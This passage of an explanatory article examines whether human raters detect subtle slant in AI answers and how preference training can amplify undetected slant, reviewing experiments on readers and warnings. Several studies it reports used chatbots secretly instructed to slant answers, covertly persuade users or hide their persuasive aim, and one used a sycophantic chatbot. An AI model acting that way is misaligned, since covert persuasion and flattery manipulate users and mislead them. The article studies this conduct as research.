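# Can human raters detect subtle slant in AI answers, and what does preference training do if they cannot?

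## What is slant, and how does a rater's choice become a training signal?

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developer first trains to continue text from a vast collection of human writing. This makes the model fluent, but it also picks up any faults in the collection, so the developer next trains it on human judgement. Raters, the people who compare or score answers, mark which of the model's answers to the same question they think is better. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind they chose. Methods that use raters' choices are called preference training, and the best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

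Slant is a systematic tilt in an answer toward one side of a contested question, through framing, selection or emphasis, whether or not any sentence is false. Raters can easily punish a wrong date or a pointless refusal, but slant may be harder to punish. If raters do not notice it, they may reward it, and training on their choices may then make the model slant its answers more often.

Suppose a city has capped yearly rent increases in its older flats for three years, and someone asks a chatbot whether the council should keep the cap. (The city and its figures are fictional.) Rents rose by 6% in the capped flats over that time and by 19% elsewhere, and fewer tenants moved out of the capped flats than before. Applications to build rental flats fell by 30%, and owners sold 4% of the capped flats. Interest rates went up in the same years. A balanced answer might run like this:

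> The cap has helped people who already live in the older flats. Their rents rose by 6% in three years, compared with 19% elsewhere, and fewer of them moved out. Over the same period, applications to build rental flats fell by 30%, and owners sold 4% of the capped flats. Interest rates also rose, so the cap may not explain the whole fall in building. How you judge the cap depends largely on how you weigh security for current tenants against homes for future ones.

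And a slanted one like this:

> The cap has held down rents in the older flats. They rose by just 6% in three years, while tenants elsewhere faced a punishing 19%. Fewer tenants moved out. Developers claim that the cap might discourage some building. A decent city protects people from losing their homes, and the only serious question left for the council is how far to extend the cap.

Both would pass a fact-check.

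### Four forms of slant

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave a panel of three language models four labels for ways a political answer can favour one side. All four apply to the slanted answer about rents. Structural bias means ignoring trade-offs and treating one position as the only defensible one, as the answer does when it ends by moving the council straight on to extending the cap. Framing bias covers loaded contrasts, such as "just" 6% against a "punishing" 19%, and uneven hedging, as when the answer states the tenants' gains as fact but says developers "claim" the cap "might" affect building. Selection bias means giving one side's facts or arguments while leaving out the other's; here, the answer omits the 30% fall and the sold flats. Normative bias is a moral or prescriptive judgement that goes beyond the evidence,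 such as the remark about what a decent city does.

The final sentence makes the slant in this answer easy to spot. Removing it would also remove the structural and normative bias. The answer would then be a handful of true statements that use a few slanted words and omit the building figures they should include, which is much closer to what "subtle" means in the debate about raters.

Journalists have long used the same devices. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) describes media bias as a matter of which themes an outlet puts first, how charged its language is and whose views it omits. It cites coverage of the Respect for Marriage Act, a US law on same-sex marriage. Without needing to say anything false, left-leaning outlets presented the law as a historic win with support from both parties, while right-leaning outlets focused on judicial overreach and possible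 constitutional challenges.

Slant is therefore a different fault from factual error, though an answer can have both. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which inspired the four labels, also separates the two, noting that bias may appear "even when individual facts are correct". It counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for one side. So a user who asks for the best case for the rent cap should get roughly the slanted answer, and one who asks whether rents rose by 19% should get a yes, with no opposing view. People who disagree about politics will sometimes also disagree about which questions are contested.

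Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the view its user has stated or implied, overlaps with slant but has a different cause. If a model's answers favor the cap but turn against it when a landlord asks, the model is being sycophantic, whereas a slanted model favors the cap whoever asks. OpenAI accordingly scores the amplifying of a user's stance separately from one-sided coverage. The two can still be hard to separate in preference data, because the person who writes a question often judges the answers to it, and a rater who has typed in an opinion may simply reward agreement with it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists whether different people should do these two jobs as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman.

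### The rating task

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs by some criterion. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The slant in the answer about rents must carry through all four steps to affect the trained model.

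*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one rating task in unusual detail. The chip maker NVIDIA released the data, which contain more than 40,000 comparisons. Each rater read a conversation and two answers to its last message, compared the answers on a six-step scale from the first being much better to the second being much better, and justified the rating in a sentence or two. Raters could search the web to check claims but could not use a language model.

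This kind of comparison gives raters an advantage over ordinary users. If the two rent answers appear side by side, a rater who reads both closely can see that the slanted one omits the building figures included in the balanced one. The advantage disappears when both answers lean the same way. The rater must still choose, and as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, not good in absolute terms. A rater who sees two answers in favour of the cap will still make one of them the preferred example.

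Close reading also takes time. Answers in the NVIDIA data average 1,695 characters, so a pair is about 560 words and takes more than two minutes to read at an ordinary speed, not counting the conversation above them. Raters in some studies are quicker. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports 79 seconds for each text comparison, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a median of just under two minutes, against nearly five for scoring with a detailed rubric. Raters took longest, about seven minutes, in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and both answers were long. These figures come from research studies. It is less clear how fast raters work for the vendors that supply the large developers, and Lambert counts data collection among the most opaque parts of the process.

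What raters look for depends on what the developer tells them to judge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a rating screen with an overall score from 1 to 7 and extra questions, such as whether the output failed to follow the instruction. Coyne notes that very small changes in a question's wording can alter how people answer it. In the rent example, a rater looking for the more helpful answer may well prefer the slanted one because it gives a clear verdict, while a rater looking for fair treatment of both sides would have reason to pick the other.

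D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey and partly a form of content moderation, and that it does poorly by the standards of survey research. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or collapse their disagreements. One of those standards is construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. For rating work, a survey methods course from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) describes this as whether a label reflects the concept behind it. "Better" is a loose concept that may not include balance. Lambert makes a related point about sycophancy, which developers often don't think to include in the criteria they give raters. Slant seems likely to be left out in the same way.

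Raters' explanations of their choices offer limited reassurance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which covers the predecessor of the NVIDIA data above, used a language model to sort raters' written justifications. It found qualities close to helpfulness in 90.1% of them, style in 5.9% and sycophantic factors in 1.4%. The raters were told to focus on substance, and by their own account they did. But a rater swayed by the word "punishing" without noticing would have no reason to mention it, and would probably write that the answer was clear and informative.

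Combining raters' judgements can remove those that object to slant. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. They attribute the very high agreement between raters in the published data partly to this filtering. If three of five raters prefer the slanted rent answer because it is crisp, and two mark it down for its missing figures, the procedure discards the two. This makes good sense for a coding question, where a dissenter has usually made a mistake, but on a contested question the dissenters may be the only raters who noticed the problem.

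### From choices to a reward

People do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. A reward model therefore treats each choice as a matter of probability. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, writes out for this purpose. For a question $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$, it sets the probability that a rater prefers $A$ at

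$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward, a single number for each answer. Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Fitting a reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible.

The formula can also be used to estimate the score gap from raters' choices. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the slanted rent answer, the gap that best fits their choices is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.4 in its favour. The reward tilt is the average of such gaps between slanted and balanced answers to the same questions. The reward model, usually a language model itself, is trained only on the texts and the choices. The 60 raters may have liked the short sentences and not cared about the politics. But if short sentences and one-sidedness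 often appear together in the chosen answers, the model can learn to score both more highly, and the pattern can carry over to questions that no rater saw.

Reinforcement learning then changes the chatbot's model, $\pi$, to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

the average reward of its answers $y$ minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL term measures the drift and $\beta$ sets its price. A low $\beta$ means strong optimisation pressure, so that even a small tilt in reward can shift the model a long way. People play no part at this stage. According to *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a university lecture, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and the reward model built on their rankings then supervised training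 on about 31,000 prompts without them. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one person's taste on one prompt could count many times over.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the choices themselves. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

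This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward replaced by how much more likely the model is to give an answer than it was when training began. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so a preference for slanted answers can influence the model without a reward model.

Best-of-N is simpler and doesn't change the model's weights. The developer draws N answers, scores them with the reward model and keeps the top one. Suppose one in five of a model's answers is slanted and the reward model always scores those higher, which is an extreme case. The kept answer is then slanted 59% of the time when N is 4 and 97% of the time when N is 16. A weaker or less consistent preference for slanted answers would still raise their share, but by less.

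Developers also use language models as raters in all of these methods, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for this kind of work.

### Detection and false alarms

An experiment on whether people notice slant needs two numbers. The detection rate is the share of slanted answers that people identify as slanted. The false-alarm rate is the share of balanced answers that they wrongly call slanted. Imagine two groups of raters who each read 100 slanted and 100 balanced answers:

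| Group | Slanted answers flagged | Balanced answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious raters | 70 | 65 | 52% |
| Cautious raters | 40 | 5 | 89% |

The suspicious raters flag most political text, so they catch far more slant than the cautious raters but can barely tell slanted answers from balanced ones. If every flag lowers an answer's reward by the same amount, slanted answers lose hardly more reward than balanced ones under the suspicious raters, and the model gets almost no push toward balance. The cautious raters miss most of the slant, but they flag slanted answers 35 percentage points more often than balanced ones, so their flags give the model a stronger push. Even their flags become less reliable when slant is rare. Among 1,000 answers of which 100 are slanted, they would flag 40 correctly and 45 wrongly.

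Published figures often combine the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into one number. Kennedy and colleagues asked ten annotators, all postgraduate researchers, to label 500 articles by language models as socialist, neutral or capitalist, and the labels matched the intended outlook 75% of the time. If a third of the articles were neutral, the annotators could have reached 75% by labelling every slanted article correctly but calling three-quarters of the neutral ones slanted. They could also have reached it by never calling a neutral article slanted but labelling under two-thirds of the slanted ones correctly.

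Automated graders have the same difficulty. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, but its own grader, a language model with a strict rubric, gave them bias scores above zero. Either the answers are slightly slanted or the grader finds bias where there is none, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Whether slant reaches the finished model depends on whether raters notice it, whether noticing it changes their choice, and whether training amplifies any slant left in the reward or barely changes it. A rater can see that the second rent answer is one-sided and still pick it because it is clearer or because they support the cap. Few experiments have tested professional raters on slant directly, so much of the evidence on noticing and choosing comes from ordinary chatbot users, people judging factual questions, and research on human judgement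 that predates chatbots.

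## Do people notice slanted AI text, and does noticing protect them?

Several research teams have given people a deliberately slanted AI without telling them about the slant. Many participants noticed nothing, and on average their views moved toward the AI's side. Whether noticing protects people is harder to establish, because those who notice the slant often disagreed with it already.

### Partisan chatbots

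Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and randomly assigned each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that set the slant. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none. Participants knew only that they would be using AI language models.

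In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure policies, discussed each with the chatbot and then gave their opinions again. One was the kind of policy liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants. The other was the kind conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They could revise the split after hearing the chatbot's advice.

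The conservative chatbot had its largest effect on the liberal policies. Compared with the neutral version, it multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four among both Democrats and Republicans (coefficients of 1.44 and 1.42 on a log-odds scale). On the conservative policies, it moved Democrats to the right (0.98), and the liberal chatbot moved Democrats and Republicans to the left (−0.85 and −0.79). The other three comparisons showed no significant effect, perhaps because opinion had little room to move. Republicans already liked the conservative policies, and the neutral chatbot had moved both parties toward the liberal ones. That last result complicates any experiment of this kind, because a neutral chatbot that changes people's minds may be slanted or may just be informative.

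In the budget task, Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut the schools' share by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans' services and public safety. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised the schools' share by 5.0.

Some of the slant was blatant. In one budget conversation, the chatbot said that public safety and veterans should take precedence. In other conversations, the slant was closer to the selection bias in the rent example. One Republican asked the conservative chatbot about zoning for apartment buildings and soon decided to support it. The chatbot's next replies each conceded a point and then added what opponents say about crowding, traffic, property values or the character of a neighbourhood. A fact-checker would have found little to object to in these replies, but the participant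 called them great points and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing.

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Among people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% said the models likely or definitely were, and the share was the same in both parties. So nearly half missed a slant that was often quite open. Some who said yes may have had a different bias in mind, since the researchers did not ask which way the chatbot leaned.

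Fisher and colleagues then tested whether the people who noticed were influenced less. They added a yes-or-no variable for noticing to their regressions, and its effect was never significant, with p-values from 0.22 to 0.96. They warn that the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Fewer than 200 people used a slanted chatbot, and the regressions split them by party. They also could not randomly assign people to notice.

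The test could also have missed a protective effect of noticing. The opinion task scores conservative shifts as positive and liberal shifts as negative, but the published tables give only one noticing coefficient per regression, covering both slanted chatbots. Suppose noticing halved each chatbot's effect on opinions. People who noticed the conservative slant would end up further left than those who missed it, and people who noticed the liberal slant would end up further right. These differences would largely cancel, leaving a coefficient near zero even though noticing had helped. A test with a separate term for each chatbot could have detected this. The experiment is good evidence that slanted chatbots sway people, including people of the opposite party, but it provides little evidence about whether noticing protects them.

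The same objection applies to a more hopeful result in the paper. Democrats who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI shifted further left on the conservative policies, and Fisher and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge weakens the influence of bias. But the coefficient shows only that these Democrats moved left on average across the three chatbots.

### Framing and persuasion

To see how the slanted chatbots differed from the neutral one, Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, label the budget conversations for 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language, false dilemmas and appeals to authority. The mix of techniques did not differ significantly between the three versions, though the difference was fairly close to significant (p = 0.07). The versions did differ sharply in framing, meaning which aspects of the issue they emphasized. For example, the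 conservative chatbot emphasized security and safety, while the liberal one differed most from the neutral version on fairness and economics.

The labels are somewhat rough. The researchers checked 5% of the conversations, and for the rhetorical techniques they judged only whether the ones GPT-4 identified looked reasonable, without searching for any it had missed. If the result holds, a rater who looks for rhetorical tricks will find about as many in a neutral answer as in a slanted one. To detect slant, the rater would need to check which considerations the answer raises and which it leaves out.

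*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether framing alone can sway people. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot and rated their preferred level on an eight-point scale before and after. One chatbot favoured cuts, one favoured increases and one was neutral. According to the researchers, all three used the same accurate facts.

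The average rating fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot, and rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that favoured increases. Only the chatbot that favoured increases differed significantly from the neutral one (p = 0.009).

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of framing. The hidden instructions told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and told the neutral one to avoid persuading. Both slanted chatbots were also told to appeal to the same value, fiscal conservatism, without naming it, but they argued for different sides. The experiment is therefore better evidence that covert persuasion can work than that framing alone can.

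Wise and colleagues also report that some participants held more firmly to their views when the chatbot's values clashed with their own, but the difference from the neutral chatbot is too small to draw conclusions from. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 came away wanting more spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one.

### Slant in the user's own sentences

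Slant can also reach people while they are writing. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on the older model GPT-3, whose suggestions for continuing their sentences usually favored one side.

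People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The influence carried over into a later survey, in which 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written unaided. The survey shifts were small by the usual standards, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

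Few users objected to the suggestions. When the assistant supported a participant's own view, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". When it opposed their view, 30% disagreed, but more than half still agreed. The question asked about reasonableness and balance together, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but lopsided had no good way to answer. The split by prior view is also approximate, because Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their earlier views only afterwards. Still, the large gap suggests that people notice slant much more easily when it goes against their own view.

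More encouragingly, people could usually see the slant when they were asked to look for it. In another part of the experiment, the researchers had a separate group of 500 people label individual sentences, including a sample of the assistant's suggestions, by the side they took. These judges placed 86% of the full-sentence suggestions on the side the researchers had intended. Raters could do the same, although it would be harder with an answer like the second one about rents, where most of the slant comes from what is left out.

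People who wrote quickly leaned more toward the assistant's side. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts finished within 160 seconds moved 0.38 points toward it, compared with 0.20 for posts that took four to six minutes. People in a hurry may have accepted suggestions just to finish, so it's hard to know how much the speed itself mattered. Many raters work at about that pace, though.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments by several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. The 2,582 participants again moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware of both the bias and its influence on them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale, and about three-quarters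 of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, also tested whether people were simply learning new arguments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, explains that a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help. Their views moved less than those of people who wrote with the assistant, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect. People may come to believe what they have written, but views also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its words. Seeing a slanted suggestion while deciding what to say may be enough.

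In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's views weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others about it afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in participants' views. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised by this, since similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

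### Why some warnings work

Warnings have worked better in conversations with chatbots. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

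One group first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and that its answers might be subtly biased as a result. Their agreement fell by 0.93 points. It fell by 0.86 in another group, which also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. That is 28% less persuasion than without a warning. A fourth group read a more even-handed notice saying that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. That notice made almost no difference.

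A warning may protect people even if it doesn't say which way the AI leans. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two studies with 3,208 Americans, warnings roughly halved the change in people's views. In the second study, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this added no significant protection. The warnings reduced the change by only about two points on a 100-point scale, because many of the conversations didn't move people far even without a warning.

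People may be better protected when they learn that an AI has a motive to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that promoted a policy. A prominent "AI-generated" label did not reduce the chatbot's effect. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 with the label and by 12.6 without it. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points among participants who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an order to hide its aim of persuading them.

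Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had less success with a warning about sycophancy in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. It did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

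| Experiment | What the AI did | What people learned about it | Effect on its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued against a user's economic belief | AI can be biased despite efforts at balance | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same | Its training data favour the other party | Cut by 23% to 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued a political position, usually against the user's view | AI can be set up to persuade and may show one side | Cut by about half |
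| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Promoted a policy | It is an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same | Its goal and instructions | Cut by about half |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sided with the user in a personal conflict | It may agree with you when you are wrong | None detected |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested slanted text as the user wrote | It is biased | None detected |

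The wording of a warning matters. Two experiments, one by DiGiuseppe and Robison and the other by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, each compared a warning that worked with a notice that did not. Within each experiment, the chatbot and task were the same, and people were randomly assigned to see the warning or the notice. The successful warnings gave people a reason to think that the chatbot was trying to change their minds or was on the other political side, while the unsuccessful notices contained little that users did not already know.

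The warning's wording may also partly explain why it failed with the writing assistant, but accounts of it differ. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias, while Science News likens it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If it was closer to the disclaimer, its failure is much less surprising.

If it was explicit, the task is a more likely explanation. A person in a conversation can argue back, and people who received the effective warnings did. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, those who had seen the strongest message wrote and argued more. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, those who had read the chatbot's instructions reported thinking of more counterarguments. Someone using autocomplete is writing their own sentence and has no opponent to answer. The sycophantic chatbot's users also had little to argue against, since it took their side.

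This would fit with Jakesch and colleagues' finding that people rarely notice slant in their own favour. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that people's reactions to the disclosure depended on how much they had supported the policy beforehand, which counts against it. None of these teams tested the same warning on both a chatbot and a writing assistant, which would be the obvious way to separate the effect of the wording from that of the task.

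A warning can also make people resist an AI without making them better at recognising slant. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot that participants were warned about was presenting the consensus among economists. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up their original belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. One of the six beliefs was that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. A person who distrusts ChatGPT's politics might dismiss the building figures in the balanced answer about rents as readily as the slanted answer's talk of a decent city.

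All four experiments with warnings about chatbots used an AI that pushed in one direction, so they cannot show how the same warnings affect people's response to a balanced answer. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning barely changed people's general trust in AI, which suggests that it didn't make them suspicious of everything. But general trust in AI is a weak indicator of how someone would treat a particular answer.

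### From users to raters

The share of people who notice slant varies widely between experiments. It was 54% with Fisher and colleagues' chatbots but 10% to 30% with Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which involved 2,012 people and chatbots that promoted sponsored products, between 11% and 22% reported any bias or steering, depending on how actively the chatbot pushed the products. The variation probably comes partly from how obvious the slant was and partly from how the question was worded. Asking whether an AI was biased in any way encourages people to report bias more than asking whether it was reasonable and balanced does.

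These figures don't show how well people can tell slanted text from balanced text, because they come without a false-alarm rate, the share of people who call balanced text biased. Fisher and colleagues asked users of a neutral chatbot the same question, but their main results do not give the share who called it biased. If it was about half, participants were barely doing better than guessing. A share that high is realistic, since judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reported bias in 49% of unmanipulated debates, compared with 49% to 61% of manipulated ones. Jakesch and colleagues could not have measured false alarms because their comparison group wrote without an assistant, as did the comparison group in the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

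Participants also used only one AI each, and most had no balanced version to compare it with, so the Republican who asked about apartment zoning could not easily tell which arguments the chatbot had left out. Raters who compare two answers with different slants may therefore notice more than these experiments suggest. The results are a better guide to raters who score one answer at a time.

Like raters, most participants were paid, but their task was to form an opinion, write a post or have a conversation. Raters follow instructions about what makes an answer good and may judge hundreds of answers. Practice could make them better at spotting a recurring slant, or they could get used to it and stop noticing it.

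These experiments mainly measured whether people's views changed, while preference training uses only their judgements of the answers, which a reward model learns from. A rater could be swayed by an answer and still rate it poorly, or be unmoved and rate it highly for clarity. The apparent failure in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment looks somewhat better when judged by ratings. Their strongest warning, which added that this kind of validation can harm relationships and well-being, did not reduce the chatbot's influence, but it lowered people's ratings of its answers slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations.

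The warning would reduce the reward tilt only if it lowered the ratings of balanced answers less than those of slanted answers. Ibrahim and colleagues could not test this because all their participants talked to the sycophantic chatbot.

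## Why is a missing argument harder to notice than a false one?

Suppose the slanted answer about rents had given the increase outside the cap as 29%. A rater who doubted the figure could look it up, find 19% and mark the answer down. This takes no knowledge of housing, because the claim to check is in the answer.

The slanted answer also leaves out the 4% of capped flats that owners sold. It doesn't mention sales at all, so the rater has no claim to check. To notice the omission, a rater would have to know or guess that some landlords sell when a city caps rents, and then look for the figure. The NVIDIA raters could search the web, but that doesn't help a rater who doesn't think to search for sales.

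Raters can also finish checking the sentences in an answer, but the list of things it leaves out is almost endless. The rent answer doesn't give the city's population either, and nobody would call that slant. A rater who notices an omission must still judge whether it matters to the question, and people may disagree about that when the question is contested.

The most direct experiments on this problem come from psychology and communication research. Their participants were mostly students and people recruited online, and none rated chatbot answers.

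### When people know they have heard one side

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) used legal disputes to test whether people correct for missing arguments when they know some are missing. In the first experiment, 137 students read about six cases and predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students, who had read both sides' arguments and voted individually. Most of the predictors never saw both sides of a case, and the researchers reminded them each time that the jurors had seen more.

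The missing arguments were easy to guess. In one case, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for talking to employees on the shop floor. Everyone read a background summary that said the union contract let the store insist that these conversations happen in a back room. This was the core of the store's defence, so someone who had read only the representative's arguments could have worked out what the store would say.

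People still leaned toward the side they had read. On average, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments expected 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's expected 9.5, and those who read both expected 11.3. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, and the gap between the two one-sided groups was larger, at nearly five votes.

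The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. These ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide after one side's arguments and 11.1 after both. The difference is small, and a range covering half the possible results hardly suggests overconfidence. But the ranges should have been wider after one side's arguments, because people with less information should be less sure.

The bias was largest in cases where both sides had strong and roughly equal arguments, though with only six cases this pattern is tentative. If it holds, the bias would be a particular problem for rating political answers, because contested questions tend to be contested because both sides have strong arguments.

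In the last experiment, 149 students each read one side of two cases. Asking half of them to first rate whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the other side to be only slightly weaker, which suggests that the gap had come less from dismissing the other side than from not thinking about it.

A developer could ask raters the same question before they score an answer, which would take only a few seconds. It would probably help less than it did in the experiment, because Brenner and colleagues made sure that neither side's arguments contained facts beyond the background summary. A rater who reads only the slanted rent answer can suspect that landlords have a good case, but cannot deduce that building applications fell by 30%.

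### When people do not know

Raters usually get no reminder that something is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied people in the same position in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They asked 1,261 Americans to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for each option and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one option.

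In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against. Yet people with half the arguments rated their information as adequate just as often as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

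The adequacy rating is a somewhat blunt measure because it averages five questions about relevance, believability, importance, trustworthiness and quantity. Three good arguments for merging deserve high marks on most of those, whatever the article left out. The finding is more convincing because a separate question, about whether people understood enough of the key details to decide, gave similar results.

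Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that their finding is obvious, since participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had withheld anything. A rater is in much the same position. Participants said they would be quite curious to read a second article, but they didn't treat the lack of one as a reason to doubt what they had read.

Some participants then got the second article, with the arguments they had missed. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough switched to make the groups' overall recommendations indistinguishable from the control group's. The researchers had expected first impressions to persist, and suspect they didn't because nobody had prior opinions about a fictional school. The missing arguments might change fewer minds on rent control or abortion.

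A rater who sees a balanced answer next to a slanted one can more easily notice what the slanted one leaves out. How often raters see such a pair depends on how often the model omits the argument. Suppose a model leaves out a particular argument half the time, and the developer draws two answers independently. In half the pairs, one answer will contain the argument and the other won't, and in a quarter, both will lack it. If the model leaves the argument out 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs will show the contrast, and in 81% both answers will lack the argument. Comparing answers is therefore least useful for the omissions a model makes most often. Drawing the second answer from a different model helps only if that model doesn't tend to leave out the same arguments.

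Even when raters can compare a balanced answer with a slanted one, the balanced answer could be at a disadvantage. In both sets of experiments, people who had seen both sides were slightly less sure of their judgement. A rater who takes feeling sure as a sign of a clear and helpful answer might prefer the slanted one. This is a guess, because neither team asked participants which text was better, but it would be easy to test.

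### True statements that mislead

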